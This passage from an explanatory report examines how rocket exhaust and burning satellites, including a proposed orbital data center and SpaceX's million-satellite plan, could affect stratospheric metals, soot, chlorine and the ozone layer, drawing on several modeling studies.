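| Lead | 3.2 | 0.03 | 110 | 19 |
| Silver | 2.4 | 0.003 | 800 | 22 |
| Lithium | 1.7 | 0.02 | 85 | 8.4 |
| Nickel | 29 | 96 | 0.3 | 99 |
| Iron | 83 | 2,477 | 0.03 | 241 |
| Magnesium | 4.7 | 1,404 | 0.003 | 36 |

In 2024, spacecraft supplied more of 24 elements to the upper atmosphere than meteors did, up from 18 elements in 2015. The largest ratios are for metals that are scarce in meteors. Spacecraft supplied 2,900 times as much niobium as meteors, for example, but this was less than 12 tonnes. They supplied much more aluminum by weight. Copper and titanium may deserve more attention than their tonnage suggests, because their atoms can switch between chemical states and so might act as catalysts, though it is not known whether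 they do so in the stratosphere.

This ratio of spacecraft to meteor aluminum is probably too low. Schulz and colleagues assume that all elements in a meteor vaporize equally well, but aluminum tends to vaporize less readily than many others. Murphy and colleagues use an estimate of only about 20 tonnes of vaporized meteor aluminum per year. By that estimate, spacecraft supplied about 20 times as much aluminum as meteors did in 2024.

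Schulz and colleagues, including Murphy, also compared their inventory for 2022 with the particles sampled on the Alaska flights. For every 100 grams of aluminum, they calculated 0.4 grams of lithium, 13 of copper and 0.7 of lead. The measured values were 0.4, 12 and 0.9. This match strongly supports the estimated mix of metals, but it doesn't test the tonnage, because the ratios would be the same if half as much of every metal had burned up.

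A second check compares the share of aluminum that comes from spacecraft. That share is 67% in the inventory and at least 70% in the measured particles. The close match depends on the high estimate for meteor aluminum. With 20 tonnes of meteor aluminum, the inventory share would be 93%, which is also compatible with the measurement because 70% is only a minimum.

Rocket parts made up most of the 1,590 tonnes that came down in 2024, while satellites and small debris made up only 270 tonnes. The one-gigawatt orbital data center in the example would bring down 4,000 tonnes of satellites a year. If 80% of that burned up, it would add 3,200 tonnes to the atmosphere, more than three and a half times the amount from all spacecraft in 2024. Schulz and colleagues estimate that aluminum alloys make up about 37% of an average satellite. At that share, the example would release nearly 1,200 tonnes of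 alloy a year. This is only a rough guide, because computing satellites with large radiators and solar panels could have quite a different makeup.

Rocket stages could add more if SpaceX failed to recover them. A Starship upper stage weighs at least 120 tonnes empty, so the stages from the example's 40 launches a year would total at least 4,800 tonnes, more than the satellites. The stages are mostly stainless steel, which would leave iron, chromium and nickel. SpaceX intends to land and reuse them, but those from several early test flights broke up during reentry. These stages made up about 380 of the 1,260 tonnes that came down between January and mid-July 2025.

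Yearly totals also don't show how unevenly the material arrives. Meteor material arrives as trillions of tiny grains spread around the world, but a reentering spacecraft can leave several tonnes along a trail about 300 km long, where metal concentrations are briefly far above the global average.

### What still needs measuring

Particle size may be the missing measurement that most affects forecasts. Pieces more than about 10 micrometers (thousandths of a millimeter) wide fall to the ground within weeks, while those between 10 and 100 nanometers can drift down into the stratosphere and stay for a few years, so the same tonnage can do very different amounts of harm. Schulz and colleagues think the match between their inventory and the sampled droplets suggests that much of the metal vaporizes and forms fine particles, though they note that it could also mean the material stays up for a long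 time.

The chemical form of the aluminum is also uncertain. Much of the concern about ozone involves alumina, because of the reactions that can occur on its surface. But models of meteor chemistry suggest that aluminum below 80 km mostly forms hydroxides, which also contain hydrogen, and early laboratory results support this. Schulz and colleagues think hydroxides could affect ozone in completely different ways. The aircraft data don't show which form the aluminum takes, because the laser breaks up the molecules and the spectrometer mostly records bare metal atoms. Even if the aluminum starts as alumina, Murphy and colleagues aren't sure it remains alumina after weeks or months in concentrated acid.

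Little is known about where the material lands. In simulations by Murphy and colleagues, it gathers over the poles before coming down at middle and high latitudes. The team estimates that if a tenth of the copper from a future with more space traffic reached Antarctica, it might double the copper in the snow there. For most metals, the amounts reaching the ground would be small compared with ordinary air pollution. Spacecraft released about 3 tonnes of lead in 2024, while sources in the United States alone emit more than 700 tonnes a year.

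*The Atmospheric Impacts of Re-entry and Launch (AIRL)* (2026), a June white paper by the AIRL Working Group, an international group of scientists, sets out a plan for filling these gaps. It proposes flying aircraft with matching instruments through launch plumes and the surrounding air, which would provide much better evidence about exhaust than the few alumina particles from Alaska. Balloons and small research rockets would collect particles from higher up, and lidar at launch sites would follow the plumes as they spread. In the laboratory, researchers would heat spacecraft materials to find out when they vaporize and how the resulting particles react.

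The group also wants to put sensors on returning spacecraft and find out how well ground instruments can observe reentries. Gerding and colleagues have already set up a new lidar to look for copper, hafnium and a gaseous aluminum oxide alongside lithium. It will also track sodium as a marker for meteors.

All this would cost €6–8 million over 12 to 24 months, on top of work that institutions already contribute. In 2021, a NASA-supported group of researchers from several US agencies and universities had already begun examining the same problem, including whether there were enough observations to check the computer models.

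Scientists and campaigners disagree about what to do in the meantime. A statement in the European Space Sciences Committee's press release *European Scientists Call for Coordinated Research on the Atmospheric Impacts of Spaceflight* (2026) welcomes the white paper's emphasis on gathering solid data before drawing policy conclusions. The groups that petitioned the FCC a month later wanted approvals to stop until someone had assessed the risks. If the AIRL program had been funded as soon as the white paper came out, it would finish between mid-2027 and mid-2028, around the time SpaceX hopes to start launching its fleet.

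## Models of what rocket exhaust does to the ozone layer

Instruments can detect spacecraft metal in the stratosphere, but they can't distinguish the ozone loss that rockets cause from the much larger year-to-year changes that weather causes. NOAA (2026), the US weather and ocean agency, attributed this year's greater ozone loss to the weather and still considers the long-term recovery on track. Researchers therefore have to calculate the effect of rockets with computer models.

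Modeling studies give their results in percent or in Dobson units. One Dobson unit is the amount of ozone that would form a layer 0.01 mm thick at sea-level pressure and 0 °C. The ozone layer averages about 300 units, or 3 mm.

### How the calculation works

Modeling starts with an emission inventory, which lists a year's launches and what each one emitted at each height. Vliex, van 't Hoff and Dedoussi (2026), in *The Role of Propellant Type, Re-Entry, and Plume Reactions*, built one for 2022 by simulating the flights of 186 rockets up to 100 km and calculating the exhaust from each engine's fuel mix, pressure and nozzle shape. Height matters because a typical rocket burns about two-thirds of its propellant above the tropopause, the lower edge of the stratosphere, according to an estimate in *Space Sustainability* (2026).

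Exhaust goes on burning after it leaves the engine. Near the ground it meets plenty of oxygen, which burns off most of the soot, but higher up there is less oxygen and more soot survives. Vliex and colleagues put the surviving share at height $h$, in kilometers, at

$$\text{share} = \max\{0.04,\ \min[0.5,\ 0.04\,e^{0.12(h-15)}]\}$$

Below 15 km, only 4% of the soot survives burning in the exhaust plume. The share rises to half at about 36 km and stays there at higher altitudes. The team assumes that the engine emits 30 grams of soot per kilogram of propellant, so about 1 gram remains below 15 km and 15 grams above 36 km. Over the whole flight, burning removes two-thirds of the soot. The evidence for this formula is thin, because the only measurements inside rocket plumes come from retired rockets such as the Titan IV and Delta II.

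The inventory then goes into a model of the atmosphere that divides the air into boxes about 400 by 500 km across, in 72 layers up to 80 km. The model calculates the sunlight, chemical reactions and air movement in each box. It ran for seven simulated years without rockets to settle, then for two more with them. Comparing those two years with a run without rockets shows the rockets' effect.

Vliex and colleagues used recorded winds and temperatures, so both runs had identical weather and even a tiny difference in ozone showed up. However, soot can't change the winds in such a model. A chemistry-climate model calculates its own winds and can include that effect, but then every run has different weather, and averaging out the differences takes decades of simulated time.

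Inventories also go out of date quickly. *New Inventory Tallies Emissions from Space Launches* (Scharping, 2026) reports that launch emissions quadrupled between 2020 and 2025.

### How each pollutant destroys ozone

The chlorine in rocket exhaust comes from solid-fuel boosters, which burn aluminum powder with a chlorine-containing salt. Much of it leaves as hydrogen chloride, which doesn't attack ozone directly, but some of this turns into reactive forms that destroy ozone in the upper stratosphere. Over the poles, the damage occurs lower down and depends on the season. Thin clouds form in the winter cold, and reactions on their particles turn inactive chlorine compounds into forms that destroy ozone once the Sun returns. These reactions produce the Antarctic ozone hole every spring and are why extra chlorine does the most harm there.

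The same boosters emit alumina, whose surface also helps to free chlorine. Vliex and colleagues cite a 1998 model in which alumina increased the ozone loss from solid rockets by 79%, and a 2001 revision that cut the increase to 7% by accounting for particle size. Large particles have less surface per kilogram for reactions.

Soot affects ozone mainly by heating the air. Warmth speeds up the reaction in which ozone and a single oxygen atom destroy each other, by about 3% per degree at typical upper-stratospheric temperatures, and slightly slows the formation of new ozone. The heating also affects winds. Air normally rises into the stratosphere over the tropics, where most ozone forms, then drifts toward the poles and sinks. About 95% of launches in 2022 took place in the Northern Hemisphere, so soot heats the air unevenly and can alter this flow, leaving less ozone in some places and more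 in others. Soot particles also provide surfaces for the reactions that free chlorine.

Hot exhaust produces most of its nitrogen oxides in the lowest 25 km or so, where the air is dense. Reentry produces them much higher, and those that reach the upper stratosphere destroy ozone through the catalytic cycle described earlier. Nitrogen oxides can also protect some ozone by binding reactive chlorine into an inactive compound, so adding the separate effects of chlorine and nitrogen oxides can give the wrong total.

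Every fuel that contains hydrogen produces water vapor when it burns. In the stratosphere, this vapor breaks up into fragments that destroy ozone, and it also adds to polar clouds. In models so far, both effects have been small.

### The forecasts for 2030

The best-known forecast is *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery*, published in 2025 by Laura Revell of the University of Canterbury in New Zealand and her colleagues. They started from an inventory of the 97 launches in 2019 and modeled two scenarios for 2030, one with 884 launches a year and one with 2,040. They ran their chemistry-climate model for 10 simulated years to let it settle, then took their results from the next 25.

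With 884 launches a year, the ozone layer was 0.17% thinner on average between 60° south and 60° north. With 2,040, it was 0.29% thinner, and the loss reached 3.9% over Antarctica in spring. The team attributed the losses mainly to chlorine and to changes in circulation caused by soot.

The figures of 0.17% and 0.29% are differences between simulations, but *We fixed the ozone crisis once* (Gunn, 2026), an answer to a reader of BBC Science Focus, presents them as yearly rates of loss. If rockets kept flying 2,040 times a year, the ozone layer would settle at 0.29% below where it would otherwise be and stay there. The confusion may come from the phrase "annual mean", which means only that the figure averages over the seasons.

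Ozone outside the polar regions is about 2.3% below its 1964–1980 level, mostly because of the chlorine-containing gases that countries agreed to phase out under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The mistaken reading, a loss of 0.29% a year, would exceed that shortfall in eight years. Gunn concludes that rockets will completely cancel the treaty's benefits for ozone, but the forecast, read correctly, is for a loss about an eighth the size of the existing shortfall.

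Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) later found smaller losses in *The impact of rocket-emitted chlorine on stratospheric ozone*. They modeled only the chlorine from rockets, at 10, 52 and 120 times its 2019 level, using recorded weather from 1990 to 2012. The ozone loss grew in proportion to the chlorine, so they could also estimate the loss for Revell's higher scenario, in which launches are 21 times the 2019 level.

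| Launches a year | Revell and colleagues, outside the polar regions | Li and colleagues, chlorine only | Revell and colleagues, Antarctic spring | Li and colleagues, chlorine only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 884 (Li: 10 times 2019) | 0.17% | 0.04% | – | 0.20% |
| 2,040 (21 times 2019) | 0.29% | 0.09% | 3.9% | 0.45% |

Soot accounts for some of the gap, because Li and colleagues left it out. The two teams also disagree about chlorine. Both assumed rockets would emit a little over 10,000 tonnes a year in the higher scenario, and in Revell's model this raised chlorine in the stratosphere by about 0.2 parts per billion. Li and colleagues estimate that 500 tonnes a year would add 0.0028 parts per billion if it stayed up for five years. At that rate, 10,000 tonnes a year would add only about 0.06, and the chlorine would have to stay up for some 17 years to reach 0.2. That seems too long, although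 chlorine might be more concentrated in some layers than this average suggests. Li and colleagues suspect differences in the models' circulation and in where the rockets release their chlorine, but nobody has run the two models side by side to check.

The simulations used recorded weather, so they also covered bad years for ozone. The winter of 2010–11 was exceptionally cold over the Arctic, and in the simulated spring that followed, rocket chlorine destroyed several times as much ozone there as in a typical year.

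Revell told Universe Today, in *How Ten Times More Rocket Launches a Year Could Impact the Ozone*, that she considers her estimate a lower limit because it leaves out the very large rockets now in development and material from reentry. Both would be central to a fleet of orbital data centers.

The executive summary of the updated UN-backed review of the science, the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), which NOAA hosts, is out, and the full report should follow at the end of the year. The review covers the deliberate spraying of particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet, which raises some of the same questions as rocket soot.

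### Launches and reentries in 2022

Vliex and colleagues included reentry and found that it mattered more than the launches. They counted 472 objects that came down in 2022, with a total mass of 4,899 tonnes, of which 86% was rocket stages and 14% satellites. This total is about three times what Schulz and colleagues found for 2024, probably in part because it includes reusable stages that came back whole.

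Together, the year's launches and reentries thinned the ozone layer by 0.086 Dobson units, or about 0.03%. The loss reached 0.2 units over the Arctic. By removing each source in turn and running the model again, the team estimated how much each contributed:

| Source | Propellant burned, tonnes | Soot, g per kg of propellant | Chlorine, g per kg of propellant | Change in ozone, Dobson units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
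| Kerosene | 43,600 | 8.8 | 0 | +0.005 |
| Hydrazine-type fuel | 9,600 | 6.0 | 0 | +0.0004 |
| Solid fuel | 5,500 | 4.0 | 152 | −0.015 |
| Hydrogen | 3,200 | 0 | 0 | −0.0003 |
| Reentry | – | – | – | −0.075 |

Solid fuel was only 9% of the propellant but caused nearly all of the modeled ozone loss from exhaust. Reentry caused 88% of the total modeled loss, all of it through nitrogen oxides because the model did not include metal particles.

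The reentry figure depends on a rough assumption about how much nitrogen oxide forms. Vliex and colleagues assume one tonne per tonne of discarded spacecraft and 175 kg per tonne of reusable parts. Barker, Marais and McDowell (2024), in *Global 3D rocket launch and re-entry air pollutant and CO2 emissions*, assume 400 kg per tonne of discarded objects. Their inventory for 2022 includes nearly the same amount of propellant but only about 2,000 tonnes of nitrogen oxides, compared with 3,500 tonnes for Vliex and colleagues. If reentry accounts for the whole difference, using the lower total would roughly halve the estimated ozone loss from reentry, which would still be more than twice the loss from solid fuel.

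Ryan, Marais and colleagues (2022), in the earlier study *Impact of Rocket Launch and Space Debris Air Pollutant Emissions*, calculated an ozone loss of 0.01% for 2019, split more evenly, with half from reentry and half from the chlorine in solid fuel. Solid rockets made up 29% of launches in 2019 and about 10% in 2022. Ryan and colleagues placed nearly all the nitrogen oxides above 60 km, while Vliex and colleagues placed most of them between 40 and 60 km, closer to the ozone layer.

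The small gain in ozone from kerosene offers little reassurance, because the model left out the main ways kerosene would be expected to harm ozone. It used fixed winds and temperatures, so the soot could neither speed up reactions by warming the air nor change the circulation. It also included no reactions on the soot itself.

Vliex and colleagues estimate future ozone losses of 0.07% with 450 launches a year and 0.34% with 2,300. The second figure is close to Revell's 0.29% for 2,040 launches, but the agreement is partly a coincidence. Most of Revell's loss comes from chlorine and soot, while reentry causes most of the loss that Vliex and colleagues find for 2022.

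### Falcon 9, Starship and soot

Most of the chlorine results don't apply to the rockets SpaceX would use. Falcon 9 burns kerosene and Starship burns methane, both with liquid oxygen, and neither has solid boosters. Blue Origin's New Glenn also has no solid boosters, and its first stage burns methane. For these rockets, the main question about the exhaust is how much soot it leaves behind.

Falcon 9's engines produce a lot of soot because each burns a little of its fuel separately, with too little oxygen, to drive the pumps, then releases the sooty exhaust. In The Space Review, Martin Ross of the Aerospace Corporation, a research organization, estimated that a kerosene engine of this kind emits a thousand times as much black carbon per kilogram of fuel as a cruising jet engine. Ryan and colleagues assume that kerosene rockets emit 35 grams of black carbon per kilogram of propellant, four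 times the average that Vliex and colleagues calculate after allowing for burning in the plume. The soot stays aloft for 22 months in Ryan and colleagues' study and about 48 months in Vliex and colleagues' study.

Methane should burn more cleanly than kerosene because its molecule has a single carbon atom, whereas kerosene consists of long carbon chains and rings that form soot more easily. Starship's engines also send the gas that drives their pumps into the main combustion chamber, where it burns again. Vliex and colleagues expect the switch to methane to reduce the climate effect of spaceflight because methane burns more cleanly. But they found no measurements or estimates of a methane rocket's full exhaust, and left the one methane launch of 2022 out of their inventory. According to *How environmentally friendly is SpaceX's Starship?*, on Space.com, Starship's exhaust contains soot.

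Starship also burns more propellant than Falcon 9 for each tonne of satellite it launches. It uses roughly 5,000 tonnes of propellant to carry a 100-tonne payload, or about 50 tonnes per tonne of satellite. Falcon 9 uses about 500 tonnes to carry 17, or about 29 per tonne. To match Falcon 9's soot emissions per tonne of satellite, Starship's engines would have to emit about 40% less soot per kilogram of propellant. If SpaceX reaches its goal of 200 tonnes per flight, Starship would burn slightly less propellant per tonne of satellite than Falcon 9, and any reduction in soot per kilogram of propellant would lower its emissions further.

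Cleaner engines would not reduce the nitrogen oxides from reentry, which dominate the results for 2022. But they would emit more water vapor, since about half the mass of a methane rocket's propellant becomes water. The 40 launches a year in the one-gigawatt example would emit about 100,000 tonnes of water vapor, five times as much as all rockets did in 2022. Judging by the small effect of hydrogen rockets, whose exhaust is almost all water, that much water might thin the ozone layer by 0.01 Dobson units.

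Rocket soot also affects the climate, but studies disagree on whether it warms or cools. Vliex and colleagues calculate that soot from rockets in 2022 trapped an extra 8.2 milliwatts for each square meter of Earth's surface, half of which was offset by changes in ozone and water vapor. Excluding carbon dioxide, the remaining 4.1 milliwatts compares with about 115 from aviation, which burned some 5,000 times as much fuel. In Dumé (2026), *Soot from rocket launches is polluting Earth’s upper atmosphere*, Connor Barker says instead that soot slightly cools the surface by blocking sunlight. His team found that rocket soot in the upper atmosphere has 540 times the climate effect of soot from the ground. The team expects the space industry to emit about 870 tonnes of soot a year by 2029, more than all the passenger cars in the United Kingdom emit.

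### One gigawatt and a million satellites

The 40 Starship launches a year in the one-gigawatt example would burn as much propellant as 600 average rockets from 2022, which burned about 330 tonnes each. The example looks harmless if judged by launch count alone, because adding 40 launches to the roughly 330 in 2025 would keep the world total below even the lowest of the modeled scenarios.

At 2 tonnes each, SpaceX's million satellites would weigh as much as a hundred of these one-gigawatt data centers. They would need 4,000 launches a year, about twice the number in Revell's higher scenario. Those launches would burn 20 million tonnes of propellant a year, over 300 times the 2022 total. Marais and Barker estimate that launch emissions would rise to more than 150 times their 2025 level, which is in the same range because launch traffic grew considerably between 2022 and 2025.

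The yearly soot depends on how clean the methane engines turn out to be:

| Soot per kg of propellant | One gigawatt, 40 launches | SpaceX's plan, 4,000 launches |
|---|---|---|
| 8.8 g, the kerosene average | 1,760 tonnes | 176,000 tonnes |
| A tenth of that | 176 tonnes | 17,600 tonnes |
| A hundredth of that | 18 tonnes | 1,760 tonnes |

The same team estimates that all the rockets launched in 2022 emitted about 400 tonnes. If methane burns ten times cleaner than kerosene, the one-gigawatt data center would add less than half that amount. Flying the same satellites on Falcon 9 would take about 240 launches a year and emit more than 1,000 tonnes.

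A tenfold improvement would not be enough to dismiss the problem for SpaceX's plan. In 2022, Christopher Maloney and colleagues modeled the effects of 10,000 tonnes of rocket soot a year, allowing the soot to heat the air and change the winds. Li and colleagues cite the result as a year-round loss of 5 to 15 Dobson units in the Northern Hemisphere, or about 2% to 5% of the ozone layer. To stay below 10,000 tonnes a year with 4,000 launches, Starship would have to emit less than half a gram of soot per kilogram of propellant, about an eighteenth of the kerosene average. That may be achievable, but no one can know without measuring Starship's plume in the stratosphere.

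The same scaling can be applied to reentry. In the one-gigawatt example, the returning satellites and Starship upper stages would produce 2,400 to 4,800 tonnes of nitrogen oxides a year, given the two assumptions about discarded objects and the lower rate for reusable stages. If ozone loss rises in proportion, as it did for chlorine, this would destroy about 0.02% to 0.04% of the ozone, roughly the effect of all spaceflight in 2022. A single orbital data center of this size would therefore add little to the pressures on the ozone layer, even under the more pessimistic assumption.

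A hundred times as much would cause an ozone loss of 2% to 4%, comparable to the present shortfall from the chlorine gases. This estimate is rough because it extends a result for 2022 by a factor of more than 80, and nitrogen oxides in such quantities would bind more chlorine and might change the chemistry in other ways. In *SpaceX wants to put 1 million AI satellites in orbit*, Pultarova reports that scientists don't yet know where the tipping points between minor and major effects lie.

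## Models of what burning satellites do to the ozone layer

Vliex and colleagues included the nitrogen oxides from reentry in their model for 2022, but none of the metal. Instruments on aircraft have already detected that metal in the stratosphere. Its effect on ozone is much less certain, and simulations differ even on whether it would make the Antarctic ozone hole larger or smaller.

### How a satellite turns into gas and particles

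A falling satellite can start losing material at about 110 km and keep burning until it reaches 40 km. Schulz and colleagues expect most of the metal to come off between 50 and 85 km, in the mesosphere, the layer directly above the stratosphere.

The air around the satellite gets hot enough to split oxygen molecules, and the loose atoms react with nitrogen:

$$\mathrm{N_2 + O \rightarrow NO + N}$$

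$$\mathrm{N + O_2 \rightarrow NO + O}$$

The second reaction releases another oxygen atom, so the two reactions can repeat while the air stays hot. The air then cools too quickly for all the nitric oxide to break up. *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery* cites an estimate that about 95% of the space industry's nitrogen oxides in 2019 came from reentry. Ryan and colleagues cite an older calculation in which 100,000 reentries destroyed 0.5% of the ozone. SpaceX's plan would bring down about 200,000 satellites a year, but the amount of nitrogen oxides they produce also depends on their mass and speed.

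The aluminum can leave the satellite as molten drops, which soon fall to the ground, or as vapor, which condenses into much finer particles. Dominik Kuenstler and colleagues at the University of Stuttgart are trying to reproduce this in a wind tunnel that blows plasma, a very hot, electrically charged gas. Their results appear in the program of a conference session, *Atmospheric impacts of spacecraft launches and re-entries* (2026). Solid aluminum shed only large drops, but aluminum powder evaporated, and the team detected light from aluminum monoxide, a gas that can go on to form alumina. In 2016, observers in an aircraft saw the same light from a Cygnus cargo spacecraft as it burned up at a height of about 70 km. So some aluminum vaporizes in real reentries, but researchers can't yet determine how much from these experiments.

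### One satellite, atom by atom

Ferreira, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Potential Ozone Depletion From Satellite Demise During Atmospheric Reentry*, tried to calculate how much oxide a single satellite leaves behind using molecular dynamics, which calculates the forces between atoms and moves each atom in tiny time steps. Their main simulation heated a slab of 1,360 aluminum atoms to about 1,900 °C and fired oxygen molecules (176 atoms in all) at it at 2 km a second. It covered less than 30 trillionths of a second. The team then multiplied the result by about $10^{24}$ to represent a 250-kg satellite containing 75 kg of aluminum.

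The slab got so little oxygen because the team assumed that the satellite burns for 90 seconds at 86 km, where the air is very thin. Flying broadside at orbital speed, it would meet only about one oxygen atom for every eight aluminum atoms, while alumina contains twelve. The oxygen ran out, and 68% of the aluminum stayed metallic. The other 24 kg combined with about 6 kg of oxygen, giving the study's figure of 30 kg of aluminum oxide per satellite.

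This estimate may well be too low. If all 75 kg of aluminum turned into alumina, it would produce 142 kg, almost five times as much. Ferreira and colleagues expect the leftover metal to keep oxidizing at its surface as it sinks. Most of the metal also comes off the satellite below 86 km, where there is more oxygen. The air at 60 km is over 40 times denser than at 86 km.

The team calculates that the satellites that came down from low Earth orbit in 2022 left about 17 tonnes of aluminum oxide. With large constellations in place, it expects up to 3,200 tonnes of satellites to come down each year and leave 360 tonnes of oxide. A press release from the publisher, AGU, titled *Satellite “megaconstellations” may jeopardize recovery of ozone hole*, calls the 360 tonnes a 646% increase over natural levels, but that percentage compares the 912 tonnes of aluminum in the satellites with the 141 tonnes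 that meteors bring in.

In *Developing inventories of by-products from satellite megaconstellation launches and disposal*, Barker, Marais and McDowell (2024) estimate about 960 tonnes of alumina for 2022, more than 50 times Ferreira's figure. Much of the gap probably comes from rocket stages, which Ferreira and colleagues left out. The low oxygen supply in their model would explain some of the rest.

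### The 30-year delay

Ferreira and colleagues also calculated how long the particles take to reach the ozone layer. A falling particle settles at the speed where air resistance balances its weight:

$$v = \frac{\rho\, d^2 g\, C}{18\,\mu}$$

In this equation, $d$ is the particle's diameter, $\rho$ its density, $g$ the acceleration of gravity and $\mu$ the viscosity of the air. The factor $C$ corrects for thin air, where a tiny particle hits few molecules and falls faster. As the air thickens, $C$ shrinks and the particle slows down. The team expects typical particles to be about 4 nanometers wide. A particle that size would take up to 30 years to fall from 86 km to 40 km, where it would be sinking less than a meter a day.

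Ferreira told Scientific American, "By the time we see the results, it may be too late." The warning makes sense if the delay is real, because decades of pollution would already be on the way down. But the calculation is for still air, and the air that sinks over the winter pole carries particles down with it. Particles this small also stick together and fall faster as they grow.

The aircraft measurements don't fit a 30-year delay for all of the metal either. Murphy and colleagues found a recent rise in lithium, which suggests that metal from newer spacecraft had already reached the stratosphere. Much of the metal more likely takes a few years to get there.

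### Why the study infers ozone loss

No ozone appears anywhere in Ferreira's simulation. The team infers the loss from laboratory work in the 1990s, which found that alumina helps to free chlorine from two compounds that don't attack ozone themselves, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate:

$$\mathrm{HCl + ClONO_2 \rightarrow Cl_2 + HNO_3}$$

$$\mathrm{Cl_2 + light \rightarrow 2\,Cl}$$

The first reaction hardly happens in open air but is fast on some surfaces. It is the main reaction that frees chlorine on polar cloud particles, according to *Uptake of stratospheric species on minerals proposed for stratospheric aerosol injection* (2026), a study of minerals that people might spray to cool the planet. For alumina, Ferreira and colleagues use a reaction probability of 2% per collision with the surface.

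The alumina can only free chlorine already in the stratosphere, which is mostly left over from the gases that the Montreal Protocol phased out. As that chlorine declines, the same amount of alumina should do less harm.

Calculating the ozone loss would require knowing how much particle surface area reaches the stratosphere, how much of it stays exposed and how much chlorine it frees. The study calculates none of these, so its statement that satellites "can lead to significant ozone depletion" is a reasonable hypothesis that the simulation doesn't test.

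### The simulation with a smaller ozone hole

Maloney, Portmann and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Potential Atmospheric Accumulation and Radiative Impact of the Coming Increase*, simulated the whole atmosphere with 10,000 tonnes of alumina added each year. That is their estimate for 2040, when more than 60,000 satellites could be in low Earth orbit. They varied the latitude of the reentries and tried two main particle sizes, with effective radii of about 10 and 100 nanometers.

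In the model, between 20,000 and 40,000 tonnes of alumina built up in the stratosphere, mostly at 10 to 30 km and outside the tropics. That equals two to four years of emissions, so a typical particle stayed up for about that long. The particles absorbed and gave off heat, which changed temperatures by about 1.5 °C in the mesosphere and stratosphere at high southern latitudes. The winds of the southern polar vortex, which circle Antarctica in winter, slowed by 10%.

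According to the study, these changes lead to "a weaker springtime ozone hole", meaning less ozone loss. A strong vortex keeps the air over Antarctica cold and separate from the warmer, ozone-rich air farther north. When the vortex weakens, more of that air mixes in and fewer polar clouds form, so less chlorine is freed to destroy ozone. NOAA's *Within 15 years, plummeting satellites could release enough aluminum to alter winds* (2025) reports that the researchers suspect the alumina would help shrink the hole.

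Press coverage often suggests the opposite. The Daily Climate's *Satellites burning up in Earth's atmosphere could worsen climate change*, which summarizes a Guardian article, lists ozone depletion among the effects the model predicted. Van Berkel's study of orbital computing quotes the original wording correctly but doesn't explain that a weaker ozone hole is a smaller one.

Maloney, Portmann and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Modeling the atmospheric transport and possible radiative impact of alumina aerosols* that their model left out alumina's chemical reactions in the stratosphere. The smaller ozone hole therefore comes only from changes in heat and wind, and doesn't prove that satellites are good for ozone. Maloney described the work as a "baby step" and hopes to repeat it with chemistry. The results were less favorable in the Arctic, where the polar vortex grew stronger in some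 scenarios, which would normally mean more ozone loss.

Even the heating is uncertain. Selina Bernlochner and colleagues, including Maloney, recalculated how both particle sizes affect Earth's energy balance and presented the results at the same 2026 conference session as the Stuttgart team. In their calculations, the small particles generally warm the planet, while the large ones cool it under most conditions. The best estimates in Maloney's study showed the opposite for both sizes, although the new values fall within its range of uncertainty.

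NOAA also misstates how often satellites would burn up. It says that with 60,000 satellites, each lasting five years, one would burn up every one to two days, but the correct rate is 12,000 a year, or about 33 a day. To produce 10,000 tonnes of alumina a year, each satellite would have to leave 27 to 55 tonnes at NOAA's rate, but only about 0.8 tonnes at the correct rate, which is plausible for a satellite weighing 1.5 tonnes.

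### Simulations with chlorine chemistry

A group at the University of Leeds is adding the missing reactions, with funding from the UK and European space agencies. It expects the particles to be aluminum hydroxide instead of alumina. In *Ablation of Space Debris and Chemistry on Aluminium-containing Particles* (2025), Plane, Egan and colleagues used quantum chemistry to calculate how chlorine compounds would behave on the hydroxide's surface. Sunlight may split hydrogen chloride while it is attached to a particle, releasing chlorine directly.

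In *Modelling impacts of aluminium from ablated space debris on atmospheric chemistry*, Egan, Feng and colleagues (2025) put such reactions into a global model. They began with 0.96 tonnes of spacecraft particles a day, or about 350 tonnes a year, alongside 7.9 tonnes a day of smoke from meteors. They then increased the spacecraft share to represent future traffic. The particles start with a radius of 10 nanometers, then collide, stick together and collect sulfuric acid as they descend.

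A surface coated with the acid can't free chlorine the way a bare one can. The exposed area depends on how the acid spreads and on the particle's shape, since a loose, branching cluster has far more surface than a ball of the same weight. Nobody has measured the shape, the coating or the reaction rates, so Egan and colleagues used reasonable upper limits and found that the particles could significantly damage the ozone layer in winter and spring.

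That is closer to a worst case than a forecast. Egan, James and colleagues (2025) gave a talk about two weeks later, *Impacts of space Debris ablation on Earth’s Atmospheric System*, which predicted significant changes to ozone if reentries increase as expected but still listed the particles' shape and their contact with acid droplets as key unknowns. Hawkins, Egan and colleagues (2026) have since begun testing how the particles' starting size affects where they go and how long they last, in *Modelling the transport of ablated space debris particles in the atmosphere*.

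The Leeds results don't directly contradict Maloney's. Maloney's team studied how the particles affect winds and the Leeds team studied how they affect chlorine, and both effects could occur at once. Over Antarctica, they would change ozone in opposite directions. The chemical effect could easily be larger, given how effectively polar clouds destroy ozone through the same kind of reaction, but that depends on how much of the particles' surface the acid leaves bare. Until someone measures this, it remains unclear whether the particles would increase or reduce ozone overall.

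### From thousands of tonnes to a million

The one-gigawatt example would bring down 4,000 tonnes of satellites a year, over 20 times the about 170 tonnes of satellites and small debris that Schulz and colleagues count for 2022. Vliex and colleagues counted a total of nearly 5,000 tonnes for that year, but most of it was rocket stages.

The table converts satellite mass into alumina in two ways. The low estimate uses Ferreira's yield. The high estimate assumes that satellites are 37% aluminum, that 80% of the aluminum burns up, and that all of the burned aluminum becomes alumina.

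| Case | Satellites coming down, tonnes a year | Alumina, low estimate | Alumina, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future constellations, Ferreira and colleagues | 3,200 | 360 | 1,800 |
| One-gigawatt example | 4,000 | 450 | 2,200 |
| Maloney and colleagues | about 18,000 | – | 10,000 |
| SpaceX's million satellites, at 2 tonnes each | 400,000 | 45,000 | 220,000 |
| Musk's goal of a million tonnes a year | 1,000,000 | 110,000 | 560,000 |

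Even on the high estimate, a single gigawatt of orbital data centers would leave less than a quarter as much alumina as Maloney's simulation assumed. Maloney and colleagues call the changes in heating from 10,000 tonnes small, so the changes from a single gigawatt would probably be indistinguishable from natural variation. SpaceX's full plan is far outside the range anyone has simulated. Van Berkel puts Musk's goal even higher than the table does, at 1 million to 10 million tonnes a year.

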